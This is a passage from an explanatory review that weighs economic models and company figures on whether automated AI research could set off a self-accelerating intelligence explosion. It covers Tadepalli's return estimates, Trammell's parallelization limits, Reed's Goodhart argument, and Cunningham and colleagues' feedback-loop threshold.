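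Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its 50% horizon and none that are longer. He estimates how work is divided between short and long tasks from 96 tasks that METR timed professionals doing. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from bigger training runs, he gets a return on capability of 3.45.

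Efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. Both returns were above 1 in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

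The capability estimate is probably too high. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems and had to pay people to do them, so very long tasks are likely to be rarer in its collection than in real research. AI systems also fail at many tasks shorter than their horizon. But if long tasks are as common as Tadepalli's most pessimistic value implies, the return on capability is still about 1.4 with his other inputs unchanged.

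A larger gap in the model is that it includes chips for running AI researchers but none for experiments. Tadepalli calls experimental computing power one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If AI researchers have to wait for experiments, both of his returns could be above 1 without causing an explosion.

### Research that cannot all happen at once

Some of that waiting would remain even with unlimited chips. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one set of discoveries. More researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine their results.

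Standard growth models allow for duplicated work, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test possible improvements, probably several times.

AI experiments also contain steps that have to happen in order. If these take 30 days of a 100-day development cycle, even unlimited researchers and chips cannot get the cycle below 30 days. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly finds that when AI systems do research very quickly, the length of the development cycle limits how fast the self-improvement loop can grow.

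Shortening the steps that must happen in order takes better technology, such as chips with higher clock speeds. Clock speeds have barely risen since 2002, and this lag could matter to AI research. But engineers may find other ways to shorten an experiment, such as simpler tests that predict the results of longer ones.

The other limit Trammell describes is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, choose promising directions and learn from one another's results. Unlike people, new copies can start with the same knowledge and need no years of training, which Trammell expects to bring a large one-time gain. After that, the usable number of AI researchers can grow only as fast as the methods and tools for coordinating them improve.

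He therefore treats effective research effort as the smaller of the available effort and the effort that current tools can coordinate. The table shows how this limit would affect a feedback loop that would otherwise grow explosively.

| How fast the ability to coordinate research improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Explosion at the usual pace |
| More slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general | Slower explosion |
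| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Perhaps faster growth, but no endless acceleration |

Trammell acknowledges that nobody knows which row applies. He suggests giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

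Trammell also lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. For instance, AI systems may develop better judgement about which experiments to run, so that each step in the sequence achieves more. In the example above, each cycle would still take 30 days but could bring a larger improvement.

### Research that improves only what it can score

The loop might also accelerate without producing the broad abilities that people expect from a singularity. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that practice requires a way to tell success from failure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks automated researchers confined to a data centre would raise scores on their own tests without learning to cure diseases or run companies.

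His argument has three main steps:

1. For most work, AI companies have text that describes the task but no record of people doing it. Programming is an exception because the code is the work itself. Reed writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", a round of investment in a young company.
2. More efficient learning cannot help where the relevant data do not exist.
3. Simulations cannot supply all the missing data, because some of them depend on what customers, voters or opponents will do, which nobody knows until they do it.

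So AI companies would have to put their systems to work throughout the economy and learn from the results, which takes time.

Evidence from programming itself gives Reed some support. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. METR's finding that AI agents do much worse when no program can check the answer also supports him.

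Evidence from other sciences is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. The narrowing is small, and AI users may have been more productive to begin with. The paper also cites research on AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. After its release, scientists did more work on proteins whose structures had been unknown, so AI can also direct research towards neglected questions.

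Reed's examples from board games are weaker. He says Claude gives plausible advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at it, because it learned from what people have written about strategy. But Dominion has fixed rules, so a company could have its AI play millions of games against itself. The example shows that AI needs practice, but not that the practice has to happen in the outside world. Negotiation and politics are better examples because nobody can write down how the other side will react.

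The strongest objection is that people also enter unfamiliar jobs without data and learn as they go. Automated researchers might discover a method that lets AI do the same. Reed replies that these researchers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This seems too strong, because they could train a system on some kinds of problem and test how quickly it learns others. Success would not guarantee that the system could run a company, but it would be some evidence of general learning.

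Reed admits that he would like his conclusion to be true and invites readers to discount it for that reason. He claims that superintelligence would have to wait for AI to spread through the economy, not that it is impossible. Companies have already put AI systems into many workplaces, so at least some of the data he has in mind could become available before anyone fully automates AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility in their model, which separates narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Algorithmic progress could therefore accelerate while broad capabilities and the economy grow at their old pace. They think this is more likely in the near term than both accelerating. In that case, mathematics and programming might advance very quickly while messier fields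 changed little, and critics could still point to lagging technologies elsewhere.

### Measures of AI's part in AI research

AI companies report that their systems do a fast-growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. The company used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. It also sells Claude, so it benefits if customers think Claude can do research.

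Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are consistent. If the tasks in AI research have to be done in fixed proportions, removing 26% of the staff's work lets them do at most 35% more research (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35), and a doubling would require removing half. The actual saving is smaller than 26% because people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

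Figures from OpenAI, which sells AI coding systems, also show rapid change. Its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, as described earlier, though they still failed at more than half. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds the systems worth running, but it measures research inputs rather than results.

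Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at about 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and index scores. The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

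Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI had no effect on productivity in early 2025, the reported increase works out to 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly elevenfold.

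Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Research output also depends on experiments, not just on engineers' productivity. These corrections all make the loop weaker than it would be at 9% per point.

But the loop could be much stronger today than its average over the 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would amount to about 17% per point, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

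The threshold is also uncertain. One recent estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort is still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if the surge in AI use at OpenAI is typical, research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but a change in a single input could change it.

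Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how strong the loop is now doesn't contradict Tadepalli's result, because he asks what would eventually happen if software kept improving in the same way and AI took over nearly all research tasks. A loop that is too weak today could pass his test later. His return on efficiency (1.07) is similar to their return to research (about 1), but both figures rely partly on the same study of algorithmic progress, so neither independently confirms the other.

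Better data would help more than another theoretical model. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable AI system adds to productivity. A company could give some research teams its newest AI model and others the previous one, then compare how much they achieve.
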